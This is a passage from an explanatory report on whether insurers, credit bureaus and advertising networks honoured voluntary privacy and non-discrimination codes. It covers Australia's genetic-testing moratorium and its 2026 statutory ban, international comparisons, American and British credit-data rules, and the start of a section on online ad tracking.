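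*Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (Muller, Gallacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews that show how worry about insurance could affect families. One woman told her children that she had been tested but refused to discuss the result, because knowing it would have implications for them. A man with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, complained that he could have got insurance if he had never been tested, although he would then have been in more danger. The interviewers gave priority to people who had reported discrimination since July 2019, so the interviews don't measure how common these experiences were.

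### Did Australian insurers break the moratorium?

The project's final report came out in June 2023. Monash University's announcement of the findings, *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination*, lists instances of non-compliance, including insurers asking applicants about genetic testing when the moratorium did not allow it. The researchers did not name the companies.

Their submission to the FSC the year before shows more clearly how such evidence reached them. A financial adviser had reported that some insurers indicated they would decline a client with a genetic test result even though the application was within the limits. Other advisers believed that an insurer who learned of a result by accident would find an unrelated reason to refuse cover or charge more. Many interviewees said they couldn't comment on compliance without evidence.

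An adviser who deals with several insurers is in some ways a better witness than a single disappointed customer, but the project also found that advisers knew little about the moratorium. The limits were easy to misread. For example, an adviser who forgot to count a client's retirement-fund cover could mistake a permitted refusal for a breach. Checking whether a refusal was a breach would have required the application, the client's total cover and the insurer's file.

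The survey of people offered testing has the same difficulty. Of 151 people who may have tried to get cover, 53 reported problems because of their results. Of the 51 who gave a date, 12 said the problem occurred after July 2019. These problems included refusals, higher prices and advisers telling people not to bother applying. Many of them could have occurred without an insurer breaking the moratorium, if the applicant wanted cover above the limits or already had a diagnosis.

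One of the 12 is harder to dismiss. A 43-year-old woman, whom Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues call Shona, had a BRCA2 variant but had never had cancer. Surgeons had removed her ovaries and fallopian tubes, and she had regular breast scans. An insurer refused her life cover outright and gave no reason.

The moratorium required insurers to take preventive treatment into account, whatever the amount of cover. The study does not establish whether the insurer considered Shona's surgery and refused anyway, or ignored the surgery.

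The industry's figures are more favourable. In the first half of 2021 insurers received 846 applications that included a genetic test result. The result made no difference in 653 cases, helped the applicant in 111 and counted against the applicant in 73. According to the FSC, all 73 applicants wanted cover above the limits. If this is right, no insurer in those six months used a result against someone the moratorium protected.

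That is useful evidence, but the insurers recorded it themselves. The three categories add up to 837, leaving nine applications unaccounted for. The FSC also said it had collected data only since the start of 2021, although the moratorium had required insurers to record every result since 2019, as Otlowski and colleagues pointed out. An insurer that asked a forbidden question and then ignored the answer would not appear in the figures.

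When the final report appeared, CALI's chief executive, Christine Cupitt, told Insurance Business that the association was "not aware of any specific examples of breaches" involving genetic tests (Wood, in *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results*). She invited anyone with concerns to contact the compliance committee. Her statement is compatible with the researchers' findings, because they hadn't published the names CALI would have needed to investigate.

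The *Joint Consultation Response* (2024) from Australian Genomics and ALIGN, two genomics research bodies, asserts that the compliance committee had also documented non-compliance, but doesn't describe the cases. Some insurers probably did ask questions they had promised not to ask. The evidence is too thin to show how many did, or that anyone within the limits lost cover as a result.

### Why legislate?

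The moratorium had a modest aim, which the Financial Services Council's *FSC Standard No. 11* describes as ensuring that people could get "a level of life insurance" without being asked about earlier tests. Insurers could achieve that aim and still leave people afraid of testing, which was the problem Parliament had raised.

In November 2023 Australia's Treasury asked for views on three options: leaving the industry's rules alone, fully or partly banning the use of unfavourable results, or setting a higher financial limit by law. It suggested A$1.5 million as a possible limit for death cover.

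A higher limit would have protected nearly everyone, but supporters of a total ban were concerned about what patients must be told before a test. With any exception in place, a doctor must still warn the patient about insurance, and every research consent form must carry the same warning. The patient may not know how much cover they will want in ten years, or whether the government will have lowered the limit by then. Australian Genomics and ALIGN argued that only a ban without exceptions would make the warning unnecessary. The Treasury raised the same concern about partial bans in its paper.

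The Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI) now wanted legislation too, but of a different kind. Its *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2024) proposed a ban with exceptions like Britain's. It would have let insurers use a predictive test result only if the government had approved the test, the applicant took it after that approval, and the cover exceeded limits higher than those in the moratorium.

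CALI's case for exceptions rested on adverse selection. It cited an American study in which people who tested positive for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely to buy long-term care insurance, and a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Australians with a high-risk result were twice as likely to buy life insurance. These findings are plausible, but Huntington's is rare, and people who expect to develop it have an obvious reason to buy long-term care insurance. The Treasury found little evidence that similar restrictions had harmed insurers elsewhere.

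CALI's data suggest that a ban would cost insurers little at present. In 2022 its members made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions, and applicants disclosed a genetic test in 1,674 of them. The result counted against the applicant in 90 cases, or fewer than one decision in 2,000. Most of those 90 applicants were still offered cover, at a higher price or with an exclusion. In return for this small benefit, the industry faced continual criticism that it deterred people from potentially life-saving tests.

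The Australian government chose a total ban on insurers using unfavourable genetic test results. CALI, the health insurer Bupa, the retirement funds' association and the Australian Medical Association all welcomed the bill when a parliamentary committee examined it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*. But the association for financial advisers warned that people with worrying results could buy as much cover as they liked, and that everyone else might eventually pay for it.

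### What the 2026 Act forbids

Parliament passed the ban on 1 April 2026, and it has applied to life insurance decisions since 8 October. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), an insurer commits an offence if it asks for or uses "protected genetic information" when deciding whether to offer life insurance and on what terms. The ban has no financial limits and also applies when a customer extends, changes or reinstates a policy.

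Protected information includes test results and whether a person has taken a test, intends to take one or has been advised to. It also includes information about relatives' tests. An insurer can't avoid the ban by asking for a full set of medical records that may contain a result, or by having another company assess the application. It can break the law even if the information didn't affect its decision.

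The criminal offence is one of strict liability, so prosecutors need not prove intent. It carries a fine of up to 60 penalty units, or about A$20,000 at A$330 a unit, the value when Parliament passed the Act. The maximum civil penalty is 5,000 units, or A$1.65 million at the same value. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial conduct regulator, enforces the ban and can choose between criminal and civil proceedings. Customers can take complaints to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority.

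Insurers may still ask about symptoms, diagnosed diseases and their treatment, even if a genetic test contributed to the diagnosis. They may also use family medical history. Applicants can volunteer a favourable result, but the insurer needs written consent to use it and may not use it against them. According to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026), the law will have a statutory review every five years.

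Letting applicants disclose favourable results may gradually weaken the protection for everyone else. Suppose 100 people apply for life insurance, and each has a parent with Huntington's disease. On average, 50 carry the gene. If nobody discloses a result, an insurer that prices by family history has to treat all 100 as having a 50% risk. Now suppose 40 of the people without the gene take a test and disclose their results. Of the 60 who remain, 50 carry the gene, so their average risk is 83%.

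The insurer has seen no bad results, but it could learn from its claims that applicants with this family history who volunteer no result are a much worse risk than before. The Act's definition does not obviously prevent it from raising their premiums on that basis. The effect would be small while few people take the test, but it would grow as testing spreads. The British Code has the same weakness.

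The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted the law to stop insurers from inferring someone's genetic status from their medical care. A healthy woman of 35 who has a breast MRI every year probably has a known inherited risk, and an insurer might guess this without mentioning genetics. Another submission asked Parliament to forbid risk scores and other substitutes based substantially on genetic data. As Regulation Tomorrow describes it, the final definition covers testing and its results but does not mention inferences from other records. The Treasurer can expand the definition by regulation.

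The Act also does little for people who already pay more because of a genetic result. It covers an old policy only if the customer extends, changes or reinstates it, and the yearly premium increase does not count as a change. Jane Tiller, who led A-GLIMMER, told the committee that many of these customers had been honest with their insurers and had paid extra for years. They could keep paying, or cancel and reapply when older and perhaps less healthy. The minister responsible had hoped that insurers would adjust such policies voluntarily, but Tiller knew of no progress.

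### Germany, the Netherlands, France and Sweden

In all four countries, insurers accepted voluntary limits before the law imposed any. Dutch insurers began a moratorium in 1990, French insurers in 1994 and German insurers in 2001. Swedish insurers made an agreement with the government in 1999. Statutes replaced these arrangements after seven to nine years.

| Country | Voluntary stage | Position under the latest rules described here | Breach shown before the law? |
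|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | July 2019 to October 2026 | Total statutory ban on unfavourable results | Reported, but no company named |
| Germany | 2001 to 2010 | Statutory ban up to €300,000 of death cover | None cited |
| Netherlands | 1990 to 1998 | Statutory ban up to about A$263,000 of death cover | None cited |
| France | 1994 to 2002 | Statutory ban without financial limits | None cited |
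| Sweden | 1999 to 2006 | Statutory ban up to about A$199,000 of death cover | None cited |
| Canada | Announced January 2017, overtaken by law | Total statutory ban on unfavourable results | No time for one |
| Singapore | Since 2021 | Agreement between government and industry | No replacement law |
| New Zealand | None listed by the Treasury in 2023 | Insurers could use results if data supported it | No replacement law |

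"None cited" refers to the comparisons by the Australian Treasury, Otlowski and colleagues, and Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski. They compared rules across countries and did not audit insurers, so the absence of a cited breach is only weak evidence that insurers honoured the European moratoria. But all three dealt with the case for legislation, and a well-known breach in one of these countries would have been an obvious example to use.

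Germany's insurers had promised not to ask for genetic test results for policies of up to €250,000, and had extended this moratorium to the end of 2011. The Genetic Diagnosis Act, which took effect in February 2010, raised the limit for death cover to €300,000 and added criminal penalties. The Act made only a modest change to what insurers could do, but they could no longer abandon the rule when the moratorium ended.

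The Dutch rules cover more kinds of information. Below the financial limit, an insurer may not ask about hereditary disease in the family, so it can't use relatives' illnesses as a substitute for a test. This closes much of the gap left by the Australian Act. The trade-off is a lower limit, which for death cover was less than a third of the British one at the exchange rates CALI used in 2024.

France went further by banning insurers from using genetic test results at any level of cover. A patients' rights law introduced the ban in 2002, before the French moratorium was due to end. Australian Genomics and ALIGN, however, date the ban to 2004 and 2011, when Parliament revised its bioethics laws.

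Sweden's case is the closest to Britain's because its government was also a party to the voluntary agreement. The Genetic Integrity Act replaced that agreement in 2006. Government participation therefore does not guarantee that an agreement will survive pressure for a statute, although Britain's has lasted 25 years.

According to the Treasury's paper, many European countries restricted insurers in line with the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine that prohibits genetic discrimination. The treaty may have encouraged these countries to legislate, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Germany never signed it.

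Legislators seem to have included insurance because they were writing general rules for medicine and genetics, so insurers could have lost their codes even if they had kept their promises. Germany's Act regulates genetic testing in medicine, at work and in paternity cases as well as in insurance. The Dutch law also deals with medical examinations for jobs and pensions, and Sweden's also covers gene therapy and embryo research.

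### Canada's late offer

Canadian insurers had opposed a statutory ban, and in November 2016 the country's actuaries sought to amend the bill that would impose one. The Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association announced a voluntary commitment on 11 January 2017, when the bill was already before the House of Commons. From 2018, its members would stop asking for or using genetic test results for life policies of up to C$250,000. Parliament passed the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act that spring, so the commitment was never tested.

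The Act makes it a crime for insurers, or anyone else who provides goods or services, to require a genetic test or its results. Applicants may still volunteer a favourable result. Insurers in Canada, as in Britain, had warned of large price rises or even market collapse. Actuarial studies commissioned by the Canadian Privacy Commissioner had predicted a negligible effect at the time, although CALI points out that they left the longer-term effect uncertain. Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski found no evidence of the feared damage by 2022.

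Canadian insurers waited until legislators had a bill in front of them, then offered a limit that covered only part of the market. British insurers had made and then improved their offer in 2001, while a law was still only a threat. An earlier and more generous Canadian offer might have stopped the bill, though its supporters wanted criminal penalties, which no voluntary code could provide.

### Where there is still no statute

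Singapore's Ministry of Health and the country's Life Insurance Association introduced their moratorium in 2021 and have since amended it. The ministry's *Moratorium on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2025) describes it as a way to reassure people who take clinical tests or join medical research. The moratorium applies to all members of the association.

According to the Australian Treasury, insurers in Singapore in 2023 could use predictive results for Huntington's disease, and for some policies also BRCA1 and BRCA2 results, but only above high limits. For life cover the limit was S$2 million or the 99th percentile of all life policies, whichever was higher. The percentile rule avoids a weakness of the British Code, whose fixed £500,000 threshold covers less as prices rise, because the limit rises without renegotiation if Singaporeans buy larger policies.

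According to the Treasury's 2023 survey, New Zealand had neither a moratorium nor a ban. Its Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits disability discrimination but exempts life and health insurers that rely on reasonable data. Australia's position before 2019 was roughly the same, except that New Zealand's exemption also covers health insurance.

Some insurers don't use genetic tests even where no statute forbids it. Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski reproduce a 2017 survey of 20 countries by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. In Finland, Greece and Japan, insurers chose not to ask for any genetic test results, although no outside rule stopped them. In India, China and the United States, no national rule restricted life insurers.

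The United States passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, but it covers only health insurance and employment. Except in the few states with their own rules, such as Florida, a life insurer can ask an applicant for a test result that a health insurer must ignore.

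## Did credit bureaus and lenders keep their own rules on personal data?

The record is mixed. In 1969 a television network showed that American credit bureaus would send reports to a company that did not exist, although their trade association said only genuine lenders could get them. In 2022 the three largest bureaus promised to drop many medical debts from people's reports, and they did. There is less evidence on two other sets of rules, one for American companies that sold people's identifying details and one for British lenders that share data about borrowers.

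The British rules are unusual because lenders wrote them largely to protect one another. A lender that breaks them risks losing the data it uses to judge applicants, which is a more direct penalty than most promises to the public have carried.

### What American bureaus promised in the 1960s

Congress discovered the size of the credit reporting industry through a 1966 committee investigation of a proposed federal database that would let government agencies share statistics. According to the historian Josh Lauer in *Database Panic*, the hearings killed the plan but also revealed that private credit bureaus were already watching the American public.

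By 1967 credit bureaus held files on more than 110 million people and issued over 97 million reports a year, according to Senate figures in a 1971 Duke Law Journal note, *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*. The main organisations included Retail Credit Company, with files on 45 million people, and Credit Data Corporation, with files on 27 million, according to Clark (1971) in *Protection of the Consumer Interests and the Credit Rating Industry*. Clark also describes the trade association, Associated Credit Bureaus of America, which linked more than 2,200 local bureaus serving 400,000 lenders and shops.

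An ordinary credit report gave a person's address, job, approximate salary and payment record. A report for an insurer could also cover their marriage, drinking, affairs and sexual behaviour, often based on what neighbours said. Details collected for an insurer could later reach an employer. In Clark's example, a man of 21 buys furniture on credit, takes out life insurance six months later and then applies for a better job. The prospective employer orders a report and may receive what the insurance investigator heard about his drinking.

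The association's 1969 *Credit Bureau Policies to Protect Consumer Privacy* included guidelines on who could receive a report. Most bureaus also said they would investigate if a person told them about a possible error. They checked that new customers were lenders, and could reprimand or cut off a customer that used reports for anything except credit.

Credit Data went further. It promised to supply information only to genuine lenders and only for credit purposes, to record only facts about credit performance, to keep them accurate, and to remove old ones. It also refused to open its files to government agencies without a court order, while Retail Credit let agencies use its files freely. Clark thought Credit Data's rules were much stricter than any bill that Congress or California was seriously considering.

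### How did outsiders test the promises?

Nobody was responsible for checking whether bureaus followed these rules, so the best evidence came from people who posed as customers or asked for a report. CBS News invented a company, rented a mailbox and had letterhead printed. It then picked names at random from telephone books and wrote to 20 bureaus for reports on those people, saying it wanted to offer them credit. Ten bureaus sent the reports without asking anything more. CBS broadcast the results in March 1969, alternating them with an interview in which the association's executive director said bureaus checked any customer they did not know.

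Twenty bureaus is a small sample, and some may not yet have adopted the association's written policies. But the director had described checks that bureaus were supposedly already making, and half of the bureaus tested did not make them. Senator William Proxmire told the Senate about another case, in which a Columbia law professor asked a bureau about his research assistant, saying she was up for promotion. The bureau sent him her police record and details of her finances, marriage, habits and morals, although Columbia was neither a lender nor a member of the bureau.

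Most people could not have discovered such a breach. Bureaus commonly made lenders agree not to tell an applicant why they had refused credit or which bureau had supplied the report. Retail Credit had dropped this clause by 1969, and the industry said its use was declining. Anyone who did discover an error was unlikely to win compensation. *The Consumer's Guide to Litigatory Remedies Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1974) explains that nearly all state courts rejected defamation claims against bureaus unless the person could prove actual malice.

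The Senate banking committee identified seven problems in the industry. The bureaus' own rules dealt with most of them somewhere, but seldom everywhere.

| Problem | What bureaus offered | What the 1970 Act required |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know a report had harmed them | Retail Credit had stopped making its customers keep quiet | Whoever refuses credit, insurance or a job because of a report must name the bureau |
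| People could not see their files | Some bureaus gave appointments or charged a small fee | The bureau must disclose the "nature and substance" of the file, except medical information |
| Errors were hard to correct | Most bureaus said they would investigate | The bureau must investigate disputes and delete what it cannot verify |
| Bureaus did not keep files confidential | Credit Data supplied only lenders, for credit purposes | Bureaus may supply reports only for listed purposes, and must make reasonable efforts to check new customers |
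| Files contained sensitive details of little relevance | Credit Data recorded only credit performance | No limit on subject matter, but people must receive notice of most investigations into their character |
| Public records were out of date | Credit Data promised timely information | In reports to employers, the bureau must tell the person or follow strict procedures to keep records current |
| Old failures stayed on file | Credit Data promised to remove old facts | Bureaus must drop most bad entries after seven years and bankruptcies after 14 |

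The Act was weaker on sensitive details than Credit Data's own rule. The House bill would have required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to check that bureaus' questionnaires asked only for relevant information and did not intrude too far on privacy. The Federal Reserve's chairman warned in a letter to Congress, which a staff member circulated in March 1970, that this might be prohibitively expensive (Cardon, 1970, in *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*). A regulator would have had to define relevance for every form in the country, whereas a bureau could decide not to record gossip about drinking.

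Congress needed rules that every bureau had to follow more than it needed rules stricter than Credit Data's. Clark believed that self-policing adequately protected people at the firms that practised it, but nobody could impose it on unwilling firms. A man with a clean file at Credit Data might still lose a job because of his file at Retail Credit. The guidelines also gave him no legal right to see either file.

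The Federal Reserve's letter shows how the industry's rules could be used to argue against legislation. The Federal Reserve noted that many of the firms already had procedures for correcting unfair treatment, and it declined to judge whether federal regulation would be worth the cost. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act that October, after the Senate had attached it to a banking bill, and the act took effect in April 1971.

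People could now sue a bureau that negligently broke one of the Act's requirements, without proving malice. In return, the Act restricted some of the claims they could already bring under state law. It required bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, which is a weaker duty than making every report accurate. Even so, the statute had clearly replaced the bureaus' guidelines as the main rule.

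### The companies that sold names, addresses and identity numbers

Every credit report begins with details that identify its subject, such as name, past addresses, date of birth and Social Security number. This part became known as the credit header. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that the 1970 Act did not stop bureaus from selling these details on their own, and asked Congress to protect some of them. It had received many complaints about new services that sold such information, and warned that these services could help criminals commit identity and credit fraud.

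Companies known as look-up services combined credit headers with public records and other sources. Their customers included debt collectors, lawyers and police officers who wanted to find someone or confirm an identity. Three senators asked the FTC to study the business. At an FTC workshop in June 1997, leading companies announced that they would regulate themselves. They formed the Individual Reference Services Group (IRSG), whose members included the three big credit bureaus. The group finished its *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles* (1997) on 15 December, just in time for the FTC's report to Congress.

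Members promised to limit what they sold based on who was buying. Approved professional customers who stated an acceptable purpose could get the most, including full Social Security numbers, while other businesses got less. The general public could not buy Social Security numbers, mothers' maiden names or dates of birth that came from non-public sources. People could see the non-public information that a service held about them and opt out of its sale to the general public, but not to professional customers.

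The enforcement terms were stronger than anything the bureaus had offered in 1969. Each member had to undergo a yearly review by an independent professional firm and publish the results. Members that supplied data, such as the credit bureaus, also promised not to sell it to companies whose practices conflicted with the principles. A look-up service that refused to join could therefore lose its supply of credit headers.

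In *Individual Reference Services* (1997), the FTC called the programme innovative and recommended giving the group a chance to show that it could work. It objected mainly that people still could not see the public-record information the services held about them. If a service miscopied a court record and attached a stranger's conviction to someone's name, that person might never find the error. The group agreed to reconsider the issue after 18 months. The FTC testified to Congress about its study the following March (*1998 Congressional Hearings*, 1998).

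In a commentary on its principles, the Individual Reference Services Group (1997) said that nobody had identified a case of identity fraud resulting from the misuse of an individual reference service. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims usually learn that a thief has opened an account in their name but have no way of knowing where the thief bought their Social Security number.

The reviews could have provided better evidence, but a yearly visit mainly shows whether a company has the right procedures. A reviewer can confirm that a customer ticked a box marked "fraud prevention" without learning what the customer did with the data. Sending in fake customers, as CBS did, would have been a tougher test. The group also gave members up to a year to put some of the principles into effect, so the first reviews could provide little evidence of whether members followed those principles.

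The most critical assessment of the IRSG came ten years after it closed, when Bob Gellman and Pam Dixon reviewed it and seven other privacy programmes for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. According to the summary reproduced in *Many Failures* (Dissent, 2011), most of the industry programmes had failed in at least one substantive way, and many had disappeared. This general finding does not show that the look-up companies broke their promises, and most of the other programmes concerned online privacy. There is also no good evidence that the companies kept their promises.

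### Why did the look-up group close?

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required banks and other lenders to protect customers' personal information. Under the FTC's rules implementing the act, a credit bureau that received a customer's details from a bank could no longer freely resell them. This restriction covered most of the credit header. The IRSG and the credit bureau Trans Union sued to overturn the rules, but a federal judge in Washington upheld them in April 2001. The IRSG closed later that year.

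The new law replaced only some of the members' promises. It applied to information that came from financial institutions, while the IRSG's principles had also covered other non-public sources. The opt-out and the yearly reviews ended when the group did. The law also let companies keep using financial data for purposes such as preventing fraud, which had been one of the look-up services' main selling points.

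A scandal a few years later involved the same weakness that CBS had exposed in 1969. ChoicePoint, a data company that Equifax (formerly Retail Credit) had spun off in 1997, sold records on more than 163,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. In 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $15 million to settle the FTC's charges, which included failing to check its customers properly. The 1970 Act had required such checks for 35 years without solving the problem, but it did give the FTC a way to punish the company.

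### How British lenders share data

British lenders send records of their customers' accounts to credit bureaus, usually called credit reference agencies in Britain. Rules called the Principles of Reciprocity determine what each lender gets back. Lenders' trade associations and the bureaus have administered these rules through the Steering Committee on Reciprocity (SCOR).

Under the first rule, a lender may see only the kinds of data it supplies. Suppose a bank sends the bureaus full monthly records, including balances, credit limits and missed payments, while a small loan company reports only defaults. Maya has never missed a payment on her credit card with the bank, but she owes £4,800 against a £5,000 limit. If she asks the loan company for £3,000, it will see no default and may think she has few debts. Another bank that supplies full records would see that she has almost reached her limit.

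The loan company can solve this by supplying full records too. Its competitors will then learn about Maya's new loan and how well she repays it, which is what they want in return. Without the rule, the loan company could study other lenders' customers while withholding the records of its own good ones. If enough lenders did that, the bank would have little reason to keep sharing.

The second rule lets lenders use shared data only to prevent fraud, money laundering, bad debts and excessive borrowing, and to trace debtors and recover what they owe. The bank may therefore check Maya's record when she applies for a loan, but it may not search the shared records for the loan company's most reliable customers and send them a better offer.

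This rule gives borrowers some privacy, but its commercial purpose is at least as important. No lender wants to hand competitors a list of its best customers. Lenders therefore have their own reasons to object when a rival breaks the rule, even if no borrower notices.

In an invented example, a lender makes 10,000 loans a year and loses £3,000 on each default. Its default rate is 4% with shared data and 6% without. Losing access for a year would mean 200 extra defaults and cost £600,000. If a forbidden mailing would earn the lender £100,000, the risk is worth taking only if the chance of getting caught and cut off is below one in six. A bigger lender has more loans at stake, but its data is also more valuable to the other lenders, so they may hesitate to exclude it.

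It is harder to tell how well lenders have obeyed the rules. UK Finance, a trade body that represents lenders, says in *Credit data sharing* that it ensures others use its members' data according to the agreed principles. UK Finance also sits on SCOR, so this is the industry's account of itself. But its members have a strong interest in spotting misuse, which makes the claim more believable than a similar assurance about data that only borrowers care about.

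### What the FCA found wrong with the British rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) finished a study of the credit information market in December 2023. It found SCOR ineffective at making changes, representing different interests, putting consumers' needs first and working openly, according to a summary in the Credit Information Market Interim Working Group's *Response to the FCA Credit Information Market Study (MS19/1.3) Final Report* (2025). These criticisms are about how the industry made its rules, and lenders could have followed all of those rules and still served borrowers badly.

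Data quality shows why, because a lender can follow the reciprocity rule while supplying only one bureau. If Maya misses payments to that lender, a second lender that uses a different bureau may not find out and may lend her more than she can repay. If she repays every loan on time, her good record may not help her with the second lender, because its bureau doesn't have it. Fixing this would cost lenders money, and a committee of lenders and bureaus had little reason to hurry.

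According to the FCA's *MS19/1*, the regulator chose to write binding rules requiring better data and leave other improvements to self-regulation through a new industry body. It appointed a working group with both industry members and consumer organisations to design that body, and the group reported on 23 May 2025. The FCA supported the design in its *Final report feedback*. It also suggested changing the principles of reciprocity where they held back competition and innovation, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *FCA final report on credit information market study*.

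By February 2026 the industry had set up the new organisation as the Credit Information Governance Body, according to the FCA's *CP26/7*. In that paper the FCA also consulted on its own rules, which would make consumer lenders and mortgage firms share data with every credit bureau it designates. The proposals also cover accuracy, disputes over errors, and court judgments that people have since paid off, according to Hogan Lovells' *Credit information*. The debt charity StepChange broadly supported the plan, but its *Consultation Response Credit Information Market Study* asked the FCA to coordinate its work with the new body's.

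If the FCA adopts these rules, lenders covered by them will have to supply data whether or not they want data in return. The threat of losing access would then matter less for getting lenders to contribute, because the FCA could punish those that don't, but the threat could still discourage misuse. This would move part of the industry's rules into law, with the regulator deciding what lenders must supply and the industry continuing to make other rules about sharing.

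### The medical debts that American bureaus removed

In March 2022 Equifax, Experian and TransUnion jointly promised to remove many medical debts from credit reports. The debts had gone to collection agencies, often because of an insurance dispute or delay. From July 2022 the bureaus would delete paid debts and wait a year instead of six months before listing unpaid ones. In 2023 they would also remove debts below $500.

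The bureaus made the promise voluntarily, but under pressure. Less than three weeks earlier, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, had published a critical report on medical debt and said it would examine whether such debts belonged on credit reports. The six-month wait came from a 2015 settlement with New York's attorney general.

Outsiders could check this promise by looking at credit reports. The bureaus announced in April 2023 that they had removed the debts below $500. The CFPB found from its own large sample of credit records that the share of Americans with a medical collection on their report fell from 14% in March 2022 to 5% in June 2023. Some of the fall may have come from collection agencies reporting fewer debts, but a drop this large and fast is good evidence that the bureaus did most of what they had said.

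The limit applied to each debt separately, so a patient with unpaid bills of $400 from each of three doctors would have none on their report, while a patient who owed half as much on a single $600 bill would have it listed. Large unpaid debts from serious illness also remained. When the CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to remove the rest, it estimated that 15 million people still had medical bills totaling $49 billion on their reports (*CFPB finalizes rule to remove medical bills from credit reports*).

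The rule would have stopped bureaus from including medical debts in reports to lenders, and stopped lenders from using those debts in credit decisions. The CFPB argued that medical debts poorly predicted whether someone would repay a loan. If it was right, the bureaus had given up little of value in 2022, much as British insurers had when they agreed to ignore most genetic tests.

### What happened to the medical debt rule in court?

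The Consumer Data Industry Association, the credit bureaus' trade body, and a credit union association sued the CFPB on the day it issued the rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge grants CFPB, trade groups' request to toss Biden-era medical debt rule* reports that the CFPB at first opposed the lawsuit, then asked for a three-month pause after Donald Trump returned to office. Two individuals and two non-profit organisations joined the case to defend the rule. One of the individuals was David Deeds, a Texas truck driver, according to *Cornerstone Credit Union League and Consumer Data Industry Association v. CFPB* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

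The CFPB then joined the trade associations in asking the court to cancel its own rule. Judge Sean Jordan did so on 11 July 2025 in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He found that the CFPB had exceeded its powers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because its rule banned reporting that Congress had allowed. Congress amended the Act in 2003 to let bureaus report medical debts if they disguise the creditor and the treatment. A report may therefore show that someone owes $2,000 for medical care, but not that they owe it to a cancer clinic.

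The lawsuit did not break the bureaus' 2022 promise, which had always let them list debts of $500 or more that were still unpaid after a year. The bureaus had chosen to remove most medical debts, but their trade association fought a rule that would have removed the rest and made the removals mandatory. The judgment left the voluntary removals in place, but federal law does not stop the bureaus from listing small medical debts again.

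Some states have banned medical debts from credit reports, but in October 2025 the CFPB issued an opinion that federal law generally overrides such bans. By the end of the dispute over the 2025 rule, the Act that had replaced the bureaus' first code had therefore become an obstacle to stricter regulation.

### Losing access and breaking a public promise

British lenders can detect some breaches, and they lose money when a competitor poaches their customers. In 1969 the person harmed by an improper credit report usually did not know about it, while the bureau earned a fee, which at one Sacramento bureau was $1.10 for a report by telephone. Cutting off a dishonest customer would have cost the bureau future fees and gained it very little.

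This also explains why the IRSG's threat to withhold data was weak. The credit bureaus were supposed to cut off look-up services that broke the rules, but those services were their customers. If a service resold Social Security numbers too freely, the harm fell on strangers, while a bureau that cut the service off would lose its business. Under the British rules, by contrast, a lender is itself harmed when a rival misuses its data.

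The medical debt promise worked without any such penalty, because outsiders could see the result. If the bureaus had kept listing $300 debts, patients would have found them on their reports and the CFPB in its sample. A promise to keep data off a report is much easier to check than a promise about who may buy the report or what they will do with it.

The threat of losing access to shared data protects borrowers only while their interests match those of lenders. Suppose all lenders used shared data to find customers who seldom compare prices, and charged them more when they renewed a loan. No lender would have a reason to report the others, and SCOR could rewrite the rules to allow the practice. Borrowers depended on a committee that, in the FCA's judgment, did not put consumers first.

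## Did advertising networks honour their promises on tracking and targeting?

Once many American advertising networks had joined their industry's main privacy code, they seem to have followed most of it. But the code promised less than its opt-out suggested. People who opted out could expect to stop seeing advertisements chosen from their browsing history, but the networks could keep recording that history for other purposes. In the early years, hardly any companies had joined, and the opt-out page often failed.

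The code belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), which the networks founded in 1999. The NAI revised the code several times, mostly making it stricter, but in 2025 replaced it with principles that require an opt-out only where the law already does.

### How a network recognises a browser

An advertising network places advertisements on many unrelated websites. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) uses an imaginary consumer, Joe Smith, and an imaginary network, USAad, to explain how this works.

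1. Joe opens a sporting goods website. The page contains an invisible link to USAad, so his browser asks USAad for an advertisement. The request includes the address of the page and the type of browser.
2. If USAad has not met this browser before, it stores a cookie on Joe's computer. A cookie is a small text file, and this one holds a unique number. In general, only the server that placed a cookie can read it.
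3. Joe looks at golf bags, searches a travel site for "Hawaii", and browses an online bookshop for books about golf courses. USAad serves all three sites. His browser sends it the same number each time, and USAad adds each visit to the record under that number.
4. USAad infers that Joe plays golf and might like to see Hawaii. A week later he opens a news site, where USAad recognises the number and shows him an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii.

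USAad can do all this without learning Joe's name. But if he registers with one of the websites, that site may pass his name to USAad, and his whole record is then no longer anonymous. By 2000, DoubleClick, the largest real network, had about 100 million profiles.

An opt-out cookie works the same way. Joe visits an industry web page and asks USAad to stop targeting him. USAad stores a cookie in his browser that marks him as opted out. When his browser next requests an advertisement, it sends the cookie, and USAad should choose one without using his profile.

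If USAad deletes the cookie with Joe's number, it can no longer use that number to add new visits to his record. If it leaves the cookie in place, it can keep recording his visits while showing him untargeted advertisements. Joe would see the same advertisements either way, so he could not tell which had happened.

The opt-out is also easy to lose, because people who delete their cookies to avoid tracking delete the opt-out too. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007) cites a study of about 400,000 American computer users in which roughly 31% cleared cookies in a month. About 11% of opt-outs would survive for six months if a random 31% of users cleared their cookies every month, and 69% would survive if the same people did it each time. The true figure probably lies between the two, though people who care enough to opt out may also be more likely to clear their cookies.

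### What did the networks promise in 2000?

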